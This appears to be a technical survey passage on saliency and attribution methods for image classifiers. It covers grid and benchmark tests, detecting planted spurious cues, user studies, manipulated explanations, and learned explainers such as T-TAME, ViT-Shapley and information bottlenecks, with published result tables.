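In a grid test, the experimenter joins several photographs of different classes into one picture, usually a square grid. The method then produces an importance map for one of the classes, and its score is the share of total importance inside the matching photograph. If the four cells of a 2 by 2 grid receive importance of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the first contains the target, the score is 6/10 = 0.6, compared with 0.25 for a uniform map.

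The grid also tests class sensitivity. If a method produces the same map for all four classes, its four scores are the shares of that map in the four cells. These add up to 1, so their average is 0.25 however sharp the map is. Guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for different classes on networks such as VGG-16, so its average there should be close to 0.25, the chance level.

SmoothGrad might also score lower than expected for a reason unrelated to noise, which is that gradients measure how sensitive a logit is to each pixel rather than how much the pixel contributes to it. ResNet-50 and many similar networks average each final feature map over all positions before computing the logits. The derivative of a logit with respect to one of these feature maps is therefore the same in every cell of the grid, including cells with no evidence for the class. The gradient can still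 vary in earlier layers, where different ReLUs are active, but it need not be small outside the target cell. Grad-CAM multiplies the derivative by the feature map, so it can show where the evidence is.

An ordinary network can also use several cells at once, so importance outside the target cell is not necessarily wrong. The experimenter can rule this out by building a network whose target logit has no connection to the other cells. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad are then all exactly zero in those cells, because no signal can travel backward without a connection, and all three get a perfect score. This stricter version can expose errors in methods that enlarge or spread out their maps, but it cannot show whether guided backpropagation or SmoothGrad is better.

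Computer-generated pictures allow more detailed tests. Nishankar and colleagues list two benchmarks that use them. CLEVR-XAI tests whether maps for convolutional networks locate the right region. FunnyBirds analyses explanations in terms of the parts of artificial birds, measures faithfulness, and also covers vision transformers. The main advantage of generated pictures is that the experimenter can redraw the same scene without one object or part. The altered picture then has no black patch or blurred area, and it is also in distribution for the network if the training data included similar scenes.

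The experimenter knows how the labels were chosen but can't be certain what the network learned. If a beak and a tail both identify a species, the network may use only the tail, and a faithful map should then not highlight the beak. Redrawing the bird without each part in turn shows which parts affect the network's output, and a map can be scored against those effects instead of the labelling rule. If the network can identify the species from either part alone, removing one at a time may show no effect, so the experimenter also has to remove both together.

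Bykov and colleagues also tested explanations against known answers, using pasted digits, as did Yona and Greenfeld, using constructed tasks. SmoothGrad did well on the pasted digits and guided backpropagation did well on the constructed tasks. But in both cases the training task clearly separated the relevant object from everything else, so the results do not show how well either method works when a network uses several overlapping cues, as it may in ordinary photographs.

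## Using the maps to find a flaw in a model

Someone checking a trained classifier hopes a map will show whether the classifier relies on the wrong cue, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, but has no known answer to compare the map with. Researchers study this by planting a flaw in a network and checking whether a person or a program can find it from the maps. A person's success depends largely on already suspecting the right cue.

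### A planted background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. Given only the backgrounds, the network predicted the animal paired with them in training 97% of the time, so it had learned to rely on the background.

They then used structural similarity to compare the maps with two masks. The first marks the whole background evenly and leaves out the animal. The second weights the background by the same method's map of the background alone. The average scores over 190 images were:

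| Method | Even mask | Weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Squared SmoothGrad map | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The third row squares the finished SmoothGrad map, so it is not SmoothGrad-Squared as defined earlier.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal the background flaw. The weighted-mask test is too easy to pass, because it compares each method with itself. An edge detector would also match well across the background, since the bamboo has the same edges with or without a dog. The darkness of VarGrad's maps probably explains its two scores. If squaring concentrates the importance on a few pixels, the rest of the map is nearly black, so it resembles another nearly black map but not an evenly bright mask.

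Other flaws were harder to see. When a network was trained with 10% of the labels flipped, its maps of the mislabelled images had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 to maps from a network trained on the correct labels. Another test compared maps of clothing pictures from a network trained on digits with maps from a network trained on clothing. For guided backpropagation, the similarity was 0.81 and the rank correlation 0.51. For SmoothGrad, the similarity was 0.54 but the rank correlation was almost exactly zero, so maps can look somewhat alike even when they rank the pixels in unrelated orders.

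### Testing a suspected cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. Each cue appeared with only one class. They called a network flawed if adding the cue switched more than 85% of other images to that class, and sound if no cue switched more than 10%.

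An auditor who suspects the tag can compute maps for images that contain it. The table compares those maps with a mask that marks only the tag. In the "used" columns the network relies on the tag, and in the "ignored" columns it does not:

| Method | Hands, used | Hands, ignored | Knees, used | Knees, ignored | Dogs, used | Dogs, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
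| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation's maps match the tag best both when the network uses the tag and when it ignores it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore describe the method as more prone to false alarms. They are right if an auditor has only one network, because the tag looks bright in both cases. If the auditor also has a sound network for comparison, the difference between the two networks' scores matters more, and on every dataset that difference is largest for guided backpropagation among these three methods. SmoothGrad's difference is only 0.01 on knees and 0.03 on dogs, so a bright tag in its map is hardly evidence that the network uses the tag.

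All the methods did badly on the blurred background, even on images that contained it. SmoothGrad scored 0.20, 0.18 and 0.30 on hands, knees and dogs, and guided backpropagation scored 0.13, 0.31 and 0.35. (Another table in the same appendix gives scores of up to 0.92 for blur on hands, but it contradicts the paper's conclusions.) A blur removes edges, so a method that tends to highlight edges has little to highlight. Even if the map highlighted the background, a viewer might think the model relied on the scenery rather than the blur.

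*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) repeated the debugging test with a planted correlation. A noise-averaged and squared version of integrated gradients beat ordinary integrated gradients and seemed the most promising for finding the flaw, which is consistent with squared maps doing better in retraining experiments. However, the auditor still has to know which correlation to look for.

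### When nobody suspects the cue

An auditor who hasn't thought of hospital tags may look only at images without them. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the flawed and sound networks' maps of tag-free images. For guided backpropagation, the similarity was 0.75 on hands, 0.66 on knees and 0.64 on dogs, so the flaw made little visible difference to the maps.

SmoothGrad's maps differed more, with similarities of 0.39, 0.33 and 0.41, but the flaw may not be the cause. Two sound networks trained from different random starts might have maps that differ as much, and the comparison did not include such a pair as a control. An auditor also usually has only one network, with no sound copy to compare it with.

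Recent experiments give conflicting results on whether a map can reveal a cue that is missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, a classifier learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training pictures. Grad-CAM did not reveal this on a misclassified test image without the patch. Another method exposed the patch by finding the training images that influenced the prediction and mapping the important pixels in them.

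The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) added a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top-left corner of every automobile image in the training set. On test images with the square, the peak of a gradient-based saliency map fell on the square 96% of the time, and Grad-CAM's peak did so every time. On images without the square, the peak still fell in that corner 56% of the time for the saliency map and 92% for Grad-CAM.

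The fixed position probably explains this, because a gradient can be large in an empty corner if white pixels there would raise the score. Someone who did not know about the square could easily dismiss a bright empty corner as noise. According to the textbook, the maps help "only if you know to check".

### Letting a program compare the maps

A program can look for patterns across thousands of maps, which a person looking at one map at a time cannot do. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that maps contain evidence of unknown cues, but that people cannot see this evidence. For each planted cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a second classifier to predict from a single map whether the network that produced it was flawed or sound, and tested it on maps from networks not used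 in its training.

Guessing would be right half the time. With integrated gradients, the second classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset of shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on the other. It beat chance even on images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the cue's class. On the second dataset it was almost perfect on those images, although a person could not recognise any sign of the flaw in the maps.

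The experiment shows that the flaw changes the maps, but it does not give an auditor a way to find an unknown flaw. The second classifier learned from 70 networks with the same flaw it later had to detect, so its builders already knew the cue. The networks may also differ in other ways because they had different training data. The experiment did not include guided backpropagation or SmoothGrad.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticize the similarity scores. In a test with artificial maps, a perfect map scored 1.000 for marking a known cue, but pure noise scored 0.965. This may be because the constants in structural similarity dominate when a map's values are very small, so almost any two maps score as similar. A study that uses these scores should therefore include a random map scaled like the others.

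Other approaches don't need a collection of flawed networks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work that grouped similar maps to find networks using unintended cues, without anyone naming the cues beforehand. The paper's own method divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between networks across a whole dataset. This method is better at detecting a tag that always appears in the same place than one that moves around.

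*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages importance within segments of each image and collects the results in a table. It reports finding cues that appear in only a small fraction of the images. Finding a cue this way depends on the segmentation separating it from its surroundings. When Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms on their own images, the algorithms isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of cases and failed on the stripes and the blur.

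### What people conclude from the maps

The 2020 study also asked 54 people, most of them with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. One classifier had learned to associate each breed with a particular background. The average ratings were:

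| Map | Sound classifier | Background classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that people did not convincingly reject the background classifier, and some still recommended it. That seems too negative an assessment of SmoothGrad. With its maps, people's ratings of the classifier fell by almost two points, although SmoothGrad was not significantly better than the plain gradient. With integrated gradients, people slightly preferred the flawed classifier.

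Every participant saw a map, so the ratings cannot show how much the maps helped. The photographs used to test the flawed classifier also had the planted backgrounds, and a dog pasted in front of a waterfall may look suspicious even without a map. When judging classifiers with other flaws, such as random training labels, participants relied mainly on the wrong predictions. Wrong predictions would not reveal that a classifier uses the background as long as each breed appears in front of its usual scenery.

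The 2022 study had 200 participants and a control group that saw only predictions. It also warned some people about possible false cues. The median ratings for the flawed classifier were:

| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad made people more cautious than predictions alone did, but it did not lead them to reject the classifier, even after a warning. Only concept scores combined with a warning led people to reject it. These scores directly measure how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as a hospital tag, that the user defines with example images. With a SmoothGrad map, by contrast, the viewer has to decide whether a bright region matters. Neither study tested guided backpropagation on people.

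Both studies also used convolutional networks, so the results may not apply to vision transformers. Nishankar and colleagues point out that each family of attribution methods makes assumptions about a network's structure, and that newer vision transformers break these assumptions.

### Manipulated maps and the limits of smoothing

Someone can change a map by tampering with the image or the network. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images so slightly that the changes were hardly visible and the network's output stayed almost the same. The map of an altered dog photograph could closely match the map of a cat. This worked for all six methods they tested, including the plain gradient and guided backpropagation.

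The score x + 0.01 sin(100x) from earlier shows why this is possible. Moving x from 0 to 0.031 raises the score by only 0.031, but the gradient falls from 2 to 0. With noise of σ = 0.05, the SmoothGrad value is within a few millionths of 1 at both points.

Dombrowski and colleagues found the same effect in real networks, where increasing SmoothGrad's noise brought back the original map. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can still manipulate the smoothed map directly, though this was substantially harder than manipulating the unsmoothed one.

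They also propose a cheaper way to smooth a map, which replaces each ReLU with a rounded version when computing the explanation:

softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

Smaller values of β give more smoothing. For a single ReLU, this smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad with unlimited copies and nearly Gaussian noise. At x = −0.1 with β = 8.7, the slope is 0.30, close to the 0.31 that SmoothGrad gives with σ = 0.2. Smoothing with β takes one backward pass, while SmoothGrad usually takes 10 to 50. The proof covers only one layer. For deeper networks, the evidence is that the two methods produce maps that look similar and resist attacks about equally well.

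Tampering with the network is a bigger problem for an auditor. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) further trained existing networks to produce misleading maps. These maps could highlight the edge of the picture, or swap the regions highlighted for an elephant and a fire engine. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only about two percentage points, and top-five accuracy by about one.

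The altered maps appeared across the whole validation set, and fooling one method often fooled others too. Grad-CAM was among the methods fooled, although it passes the randomization tests. Heo and colleagues give the example of a developer who hides a model's bias from a regulator instead of fixing it. SmoothGrad may offer less protection here, because the maps it averages from nearby images may also be misleading.

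### From a suspicion to an experiment

A map can still be useful if it only suggests what to test. Adebayo and colleagues mention a well-known example in which LIME showed a classifier using snow to recognise wolves. To check such a suspicion, one can change the snow and see whether the prediction changes. Their measure of a planted flaw works this way. It takes images without the cue that the network does not assign to the suspected class, adds the cue and counts how many switch to that class:

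```
@torch.no_grad()
def cue_score(model, images, add_cue, c):
    other = images[model(images).argmax(1) != c]
    changed = model(add_cue(other)).argmax(1)
    return (changed == c).float().mean()
```

If 360 of 400 such X-rays switch after someone pastes in the tag, the score is 0.9. Any pasted object might disturb the network, so it helps to repeat the test with a meaningless patch of the same size and brightness. If that patch scores near zero, the tag itself is almost certainly responsible.

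This experiment does not use a map, so a manipulated map cannot distort its result. It also works for cues that maps show poorly, since `add_cue` can blur the background as well as paste in a tag. To confirm with maps that a network relies on a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining images that contain the cue and choosing the class it would favour. An auditor with no particular cue in mind could start with images that have different backgrounds or come from different hospitals or cameras, since some of them are then more likely to contain a cue the network relies on.

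*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses attribution maps from trained vision models to locate regions that seem to support a shortcut or the real task. It then intervenes on those regions, keeping the models' weights fixed, to see whether performance changes.

A low score from adding the cue does not rule out that the network relies on it, because the cue may affect the output only in combination with something else, such as the grain of a particular scanner's images. Removing the cue from images that already contain it tests for this, since those images keep the rest of the combination.

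## How learned attention explanations work and how they have scored against these baselines

A module trained once to explain a given classifier avoids the dozens of backward passes that SmoothGrad requires for each image. Published comparisons do not consistently include guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad. The T-TAME tables include neither method, the ViT-Shapley tables include SmoothGrad, and the tables for a learned information bottleneck include both.

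### Attention weights inside a transformer

Many people read a vision transformer's attention weights as an explanation of its predictions. In each self-attention layer, every patch receives a weighted average of vectors computed from all the patches. So does the class token, an extra vector that collects information for the final prediction. A patch with a larger weight contributes more to the class token.

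A large attention weight does not always mean a large contribution. Suppose the class token gives a weight of 0.9 to a patch whose value is 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a patch whose value is 5. The contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, so the patch with less attention contributes more. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, add that attention is only one step in a long sequence of nonlinear operations.

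Attention rollout combines the layers. If Aˡ is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over the layer's parallel sets of weights, and the identity matrix I represents the skip connection, rollout computes:

R = (Aᴸ + I) ⋯ (A² + I)(A¹ + I)

The map is the class token's row of R. The formula does not include the class being explained, so "cat" and "dog" always get the same map for a given image.

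*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) measured class sensitivity on vision transformers of four sizes, using the rank correlation ρ between the maps for the top class and the runner-up. The results fit the formula (1 − ρ)/2, which gives 0 for identical maps and 0.5 for unrelated ones. The paper prints it as 1 − ρ/2, which would give identical maps a score of 0.5. Rollout scored 0.000 at every size because its maps don't depend on the class. A version of LRP for transformers, which takes the class into account, scored only 0.027 on the mid-sized ViT-B.

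Their own method multiplies the attention between two patches by the Grad-CAM scores of both, and scored 0.259 on ViT-B. Its deletion area on ViT-B was also lower than rollout's (0.249 compared with 0.397), but on the smallest transformer it was higher (0.200 compared with 0.187). Grad-CAM is an essential baseline for this method because it supplies all of the class information.

### From L-CAM to T-TAME

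*Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2022) introduced L-CAM, which inserts a trainable attention module into a frozen convolutional classifier. The module turns the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into an attribution map. During training, the L-CAM-Fm version multiplies this map by the feature maps, and the L-CAM-Img version multiplies it by the input image. Both versions train the module to find the regions the classification depends on. *TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2023) extended the idea to feature maps from several layers, and T-TAME extended it to vision transformers.

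T-TAME computes a map in four steps:

1. The classifier processes the image as usual, and the module reads the feature maps of three layers. In ResNet-50 these are the outputs of the last three stages, and in a vision transformer those of the last three blocks.
2. For a transformer, an adapter drops the class token and arranges the 196 patch vectors in a 14 by 14 grid.
3. A separate branch processes each feature map with a 1 by 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position without looking at neighbouring positions. The branch also enlarges the result to the size of the largest feature map.
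4. A final 1 by 1 convolution combines the three branches into one map per class, and a sigmoid function squeezes the values into the range from 0 to 1.

For ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, these convolutions have about nine million weights, compared with about 25 million in the classifier. With that many weights, the module can learn a good deal about where objects usually are, so a sensible-looking map may come partly from the module as well as from the classifier.

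The training step multiplies the map for the predicted class with the image and passes the masked picture through the frozen classifier. The loss then flows back through the classifier and adjusts only the module. With the settings that Ntrougkas and colleagues chose, it is:

Loss = 1.5 × CE + 2 × (A + 0.005 × V)

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to its original prediction when given the masked picture. It is low if the mask keeps the evidence for that class. A is the mean of the map's values raised to the power 0.3, which penalises large bright areas. V is half the mean squared difference between neighbouring values, which penalises ragged maps.

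Without A, the module could simply leave the whole image visible. Suppose the classifier gives its original class the probabilities below. Ignoring V and the maps of other classes, the loss favours the map that keeps a quarter of the image:

| Map | Probability | 1.5 × CE | 2 × A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 0.90 | 0.16 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Keeps a quarter | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
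| Keeps nothing | 0.001 | 10.36 | 0 | 10.36 |

The exponent of 0.3 discourages faint values. Lowering a value from 0.01 to 0 reduces the penalty by 0.25, more than lowering a value from 1 to 0.5, which reduces it by 0.19. The module therefore learns to make unimportant regions almost completely dark.

The cross-entropy covers only the predicted class, but A and V also cover the maps of some randomly chosen other classes. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog and the classifier predicts "cat", training on it only pushes the "dog" map to be dark and smooth. The module has to learn where dogs are from images that the classifier labels "dog". Swapping classes on photographs with two objects is therefore a demanding test for T-TAME.

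The colour of a masked region also depends on the type of network. For convolutional networks, T-TAME multiplies the image by the map before normalising the pixel values, so a masked region turns black. For transformers, it normalises first, so the region takes the average colour of the dataset. Using the transformer order on ResNet-50, for both training and testing, raised the average drop with the highest-valued half of the map from 27.88% to 73.56%. Switching the order on the vision transformer changed the same score by less than two percentage points.

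At test time, the method needs only one forward pass, and Ntrougkas and colleagues rescale each map to the range 0 to 1 instead of applying the sigmoid. This keeps the ranking of the cells but changes their values, so the final map is not exactly the mask the module learned to produce.

Training a learned attention method saves computation over SmoothGrad only if the method then explains a large number of images. If a backward pass to the pixels takes about as long as a forward pass, each training image requires about three passes, with one forward pass each for the original and masked pictures and one backward pass. An epoch over ImageNet's 1.3 million training images therefore takes about 3.9 million passes. SmoothGrad with 50 copies takes 100 passes per map, so one epoch requires as much computation as about 39,000 SmoothGrad maps. Ntrougkas and colleagues tried between one and eight epochs.

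### What T-TAME has beaten

T-TAME's tables compare it with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, RISE and Iterated Integrated Attributions. They also include L-CAM-Img for convolutional networks and a version of LRP for the transformer, but not guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient or a random map.

The average drop in the table below comes from 2,000 ImageNet images. "Top 15%" means that the mask keeps only the highest-ranked 15% of the pixels. Lower values are better:

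| Network and mask | Grad-CAM | RISE | L-CAM-Img | T-TAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, whole map | 32.12 | 8.74 | 12.15 | 9.33 |
| VGG-16, top 15% | 84.15 | 78.70 | 74.23 | 73.29 |
| ResNet-50, whole map | 13.61 | 11.12 | 11.09 | 7.81 |
| ResNet-50, top 15% | 78.61 | 82.05 | 79.41 | 78.58 |
| ViT-B-16, whole map | 37.19 | 13.52 | – | 8.19 |
| ViT-B-16, top 15% | 73.11 | 79.56 | – | 72.89 |

T-TAME clearly beats Grad-CAM when the whole map is used. When only the top 15% of the map is used, the two are nearly tied on ResNet-50 and the vision transformer. Average drop favours bright maps, so much of T-TAME's whole-map lead may come from brightness rather than a better ranking. T-TAME's training loss also rewards nearly the same thing that average drop measures.

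T-TAME's results on ResNet-50 are less favourable under ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels. When the most important pixels were removed first, where lower confidence is better, T-TAME and Grad-CAM again nearly tied, with averages of 25.83% and 25.95%, while RISE did better at 23.80%. When the least important pixels were removed first, where higher confidence is better, Grad-CAM averaged 80.35% and T-TAME only 75.35%. L-CAM-Img also beat T-TAME on both measures. Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute this to overly smooth maps that order the less important pixels poorly. On the vision transformer, T-TAME beat Grad-CAM by about three points on both measures.

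Using several layers instead of one seems to make little difference. With a single layer, the average drop for the top 15% was 74.19% on VGG-16, 79.59% on ResNet-50 and 72.97% on the transformer. All three are within about one point of the results with three layers. On both convolutional networks, two layers did slightly better than three.

Ntrougkas and colleagues also show an example of a randomization test in which the map changes drastically as more of the transformer is randomized. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the module learned to use features from a trained classifier and would probably produce a different map if given any unfamiliar ones. Another limitation is that randomizing only the output layer cannot change the map for a fixed class, because the module takes its input from earlier layers. A proper test would retrain the module for each randomized classifier.

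### How ViT-Shapley predicts contributions

ViT-Shapley trains a second vision transformer to predict Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are patches, and v(s) is the class probability when the classifier sees only the patches in the set s. A patch's Shapley value is the average change in v when it joins a set of other patches:

φᵢ = (1/d) Σₛ [v(s ∪ {i}) − v(s)] / C(d − 1, |s|)

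The sum covers every set s of patches that excludes patch i. Here d is the total number of patches, |s| is the number of patches in s, and C(d − 1, |s|) is the number of sets of that size that exclude patch i.

Suppose an image has two patches. The probability is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.9 with both. The first patch adds 0.4 on its own and 0.6 when it joins the second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.5. The second adds 0.2 on its own and 0.4 when it joins the first, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the full rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

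With 196 patches, there are about 10⁵⁹ possible sets of patches, far too many to try. Covert and colleagues use two stages to avoid trying them all. They first fine-tune a copy of the classifier on images with random patches hidden by attention masking, so that the copy's predictions stay close to the original's predictions for the full image. Without this fine-tuning, classifiers handled missing patches well only when up to about a quarter of the image was missing.

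They then train the explainer to minimise the average of:

(v(s) − v(∅) − Σᵢ∈ₛ φᵢ)²

Here ∅ is the empty set, and the explainer's values must add up to v(all) − v(∅). To enforce this, the last step spreads any difference evenly over the patches. In the two-patch example, the loss compares φ₁ with 0.4 and φ₂ with 0.2, but the two values must add up to 0.8. The loss is smallest when 0.1 is added to each, which gives the Shapley values 0.5 and 0.3. The explainer can therefore learn Shapley values without correct ones to train on.

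Covert and colleagues prove that the average distance between the predicted and the true values is at most √(2H(L − L*)), where L is the explainer's loss, L* is the lowest possible loss and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). For d = 196 patches, H is about 5.85, so a loss only 0.01 above its minimum still gives a bound of 0.34, which is large for values that add up to at most 1. They acknowledge that the bound is loose and that L* is unknown. Better evidence comes from experiments, in which one pass of the explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, with 120,000 evaluations of the classifier.

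Training on two consumer graphics cards took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA, a set of X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. The resulting explanations apply to the fine-tuned copy, not the original classifier. The two should agree on complete images, but the copy may rely on different patches.

### SmoothGrad against ViT-Shapley

Covert and colleagues compare ViT-Shapley with last-layer attention, attention rollout, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, LRP, RISE, removing one patch at a time, and a random order. They do not include guided backpropagation, as expected for a transformer without ReLUs.

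They ran SmoothGrad and VarGrad in Captum with 10 noisy copies, and their description of the baselines gives no noise level. They tried computing gradients for both the pixels and the vectors that represent the patches inside the transformer. For SmoothGrad, they averaged the gradients over the copies, took absolute values, and summed these within each patch.

These are the scores for the correct class on 1,000 ImageNette images and on MURA images that the classifier labelled abnormal. The 95% confidence intervals for deletion extend at most 0.018 to either side:

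| Map | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.847 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.592 |
| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.692 |
| Plain gradient, pixels | 0.938 | 0.860 | 0.561 |
| Plain gradient, patch vectors | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.537 |
| SmoothGrad, pixels | 0.960 | 0.779 | 0.634 |
| SmoothGrad, patch vectors | 0.947 | 0.942 | 0.813 |
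| VarGrad, pixels | 0.948 | 0.796 | 0.660 |
| VarGrad, patch vectors | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.823 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.551 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.573 |
| ViT-Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.307 |

ViT-Shapley has the best score in every column, and its lead on MURA is very large. But the main text reports only the patch-vector versions of the gradient methods, and says that SmoothGrad and VarGrad fail to beat a random order. This is not true of the pixel versions in the appendix. On ImageNette, the pixel version of SmoothGrad ties with LRP for the best deletion score among the baselines. The same amount of noise may be mild for pixels but overwhelming for patch vectors, which would explain why switching to patch vectors hurt SmoothGrad so much and didn't hurt the plain gradient.

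Smoothing did not always help, even with pixels. On MURA, the plain gradient had a better deletion score than SmoothGrad in both versions. Although last-layer attention cannot distinguish between classes, it also beat SmoothGrad on MURA and nearly matched it on ImageNette.

On ImageNette, ViT-Shapley and SmoothGrad had similar faithfulness correlations, 0.711 and 0.703, with overlapping confidence intervals. The test here removed patches instead of pixels. Nearly every method whose values are all positive scored between 0.65 and 0.71, probably because the test removes anything from a few patches to almost all of them. Removing more patches takes away more total importance and usually lowers the probability, so even a uniform map should get a high correlation. The similar scores are therefore not good evidence that SmoothGrad is as faithful as ViT-Shapley. On MURA, ViT-Shapley scored 0.707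 and SmoothGrad 0.617.

The maps for incorrect classes differ more. Averaged over the other nine classes of ImageNette, inserting patches in ViT-Shapley's order gave an area under the curve of 0.093, compared with 0.023 for RISE, 0.006 for SmoothGrad and 0.005 for a random order. SmoothGrad does poorly here partly because it uses absolute values, which give a patch that lowers the probability of "church" the same importance as one that raises it. Inserting the highest-ranked patches may therefore add evidence against the class.

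The deletion test removes patches from the same fine-tuned copy that ViT-Shapley learned from, which gives ViT-Shapley an advantage. Covert and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a separately trained classifier, and ViT-Shapley still did best. With ROAR-style retraining, however, several baselines beat it when the most important patches were removed first. Covert and colleagues suspected that the retrained network was using the shape and position of the gaps. When they retrained without giving the network the patches' positions, accuracy again fell fastest with ViT-Shapley when few patches were removed, which supports their explanation.

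### Learning where the classifier tolerates noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, replace parts of a feature map with noise and look for the parts that the classifier can do without. This is a learned mask rather than attention in the strict sense. If R is a value in the feature map, the classifier receives:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

The noise ε has the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as R usually has. With λ = 1 the value passes through unchanged, and with λ = 0 only noise remains. The information that gets through is at most:

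−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²(R − μ)²/σ²] − ½

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. For a value one standard deviation above the mean, the result is 0 bits at λ = 0, about 0.6 at λ = 0.5 and 3.2 at λ = 0.9. The map shows the total over all channels at each position.

The loss is the classifier's cross-entropy plus β times the total information, so a region stays visible only if it helps the classification enough. In the per-sample version, Schulz and colleagues optimise λ separately for each image, in 10 steps with 10 noisy copies each. In the readout version, they train a small network of three 1 by 1 convolutions on ImageNet for 20 epochs to predict λ directly from feature maps at several depths. During training, a first forward pass collects these feature maps and a second one applies the noise. After training, one forward pass is enough. The readout network does not take a class as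 input, so it gives one map per image instead of one per class.

A score of zero bits guarantees that the classifier does not need the region, a guarantee no gradient method can offer. Schulz and colleagues point out that the classifier may still use the region when no noise is present. In a photograph with two identical dogs, for example, either dog could be enough for the classification, so the map might leave out one that the classifier normally uses. The guarantee applies to positions in a feature map, each of which draws on a larger area of the picture.

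Their comparison includes both guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, along with a random map, two gradient maps, occlusion, integrated gradients, PatternAttribution, LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. They used the settings recommended by each method's authors. The degradation test removes tiles from most to least important and from least to most important, then measures the area between the two confidence curves. The box score is the share of the highest-ranked pixels inside a box around the object, taking as many pixels as the box contains. Higher values are better in both tests:

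| Method | ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | ResNet-50, 14×14 | ResNet-50, box | VGG-16, 8×8 | VGG-16, 14×14 | VGG-16, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.388 | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.373 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.502 | 0.439 | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.399 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.465 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.468 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.419 |
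| Readout | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.490 | 0.536 | 0.437 |
| Per-sample | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.620 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.593 |

The readout network beat guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad in every column, though it led guided backpropagation by only 0.02 to 0.05 in the degradation test. Grad-CAM tied with the readout network on ResNet-50 with small tiles and beat it in two of the other three degradation columns. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies two maps that need no training, beat the readout network in all four degradation columns, even though the network had been trained for 20 epochs.

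The per-sample version did much better, particularly on the box score, and Schulz and colleagues recommend it over the readout version. Learning across a whole dataset made the method faster but less accurate. Schulz and colleagues tuned their own methods on the degradation test, so the box score is the fairer comparison, although it measures localisation rather than faithfulness.

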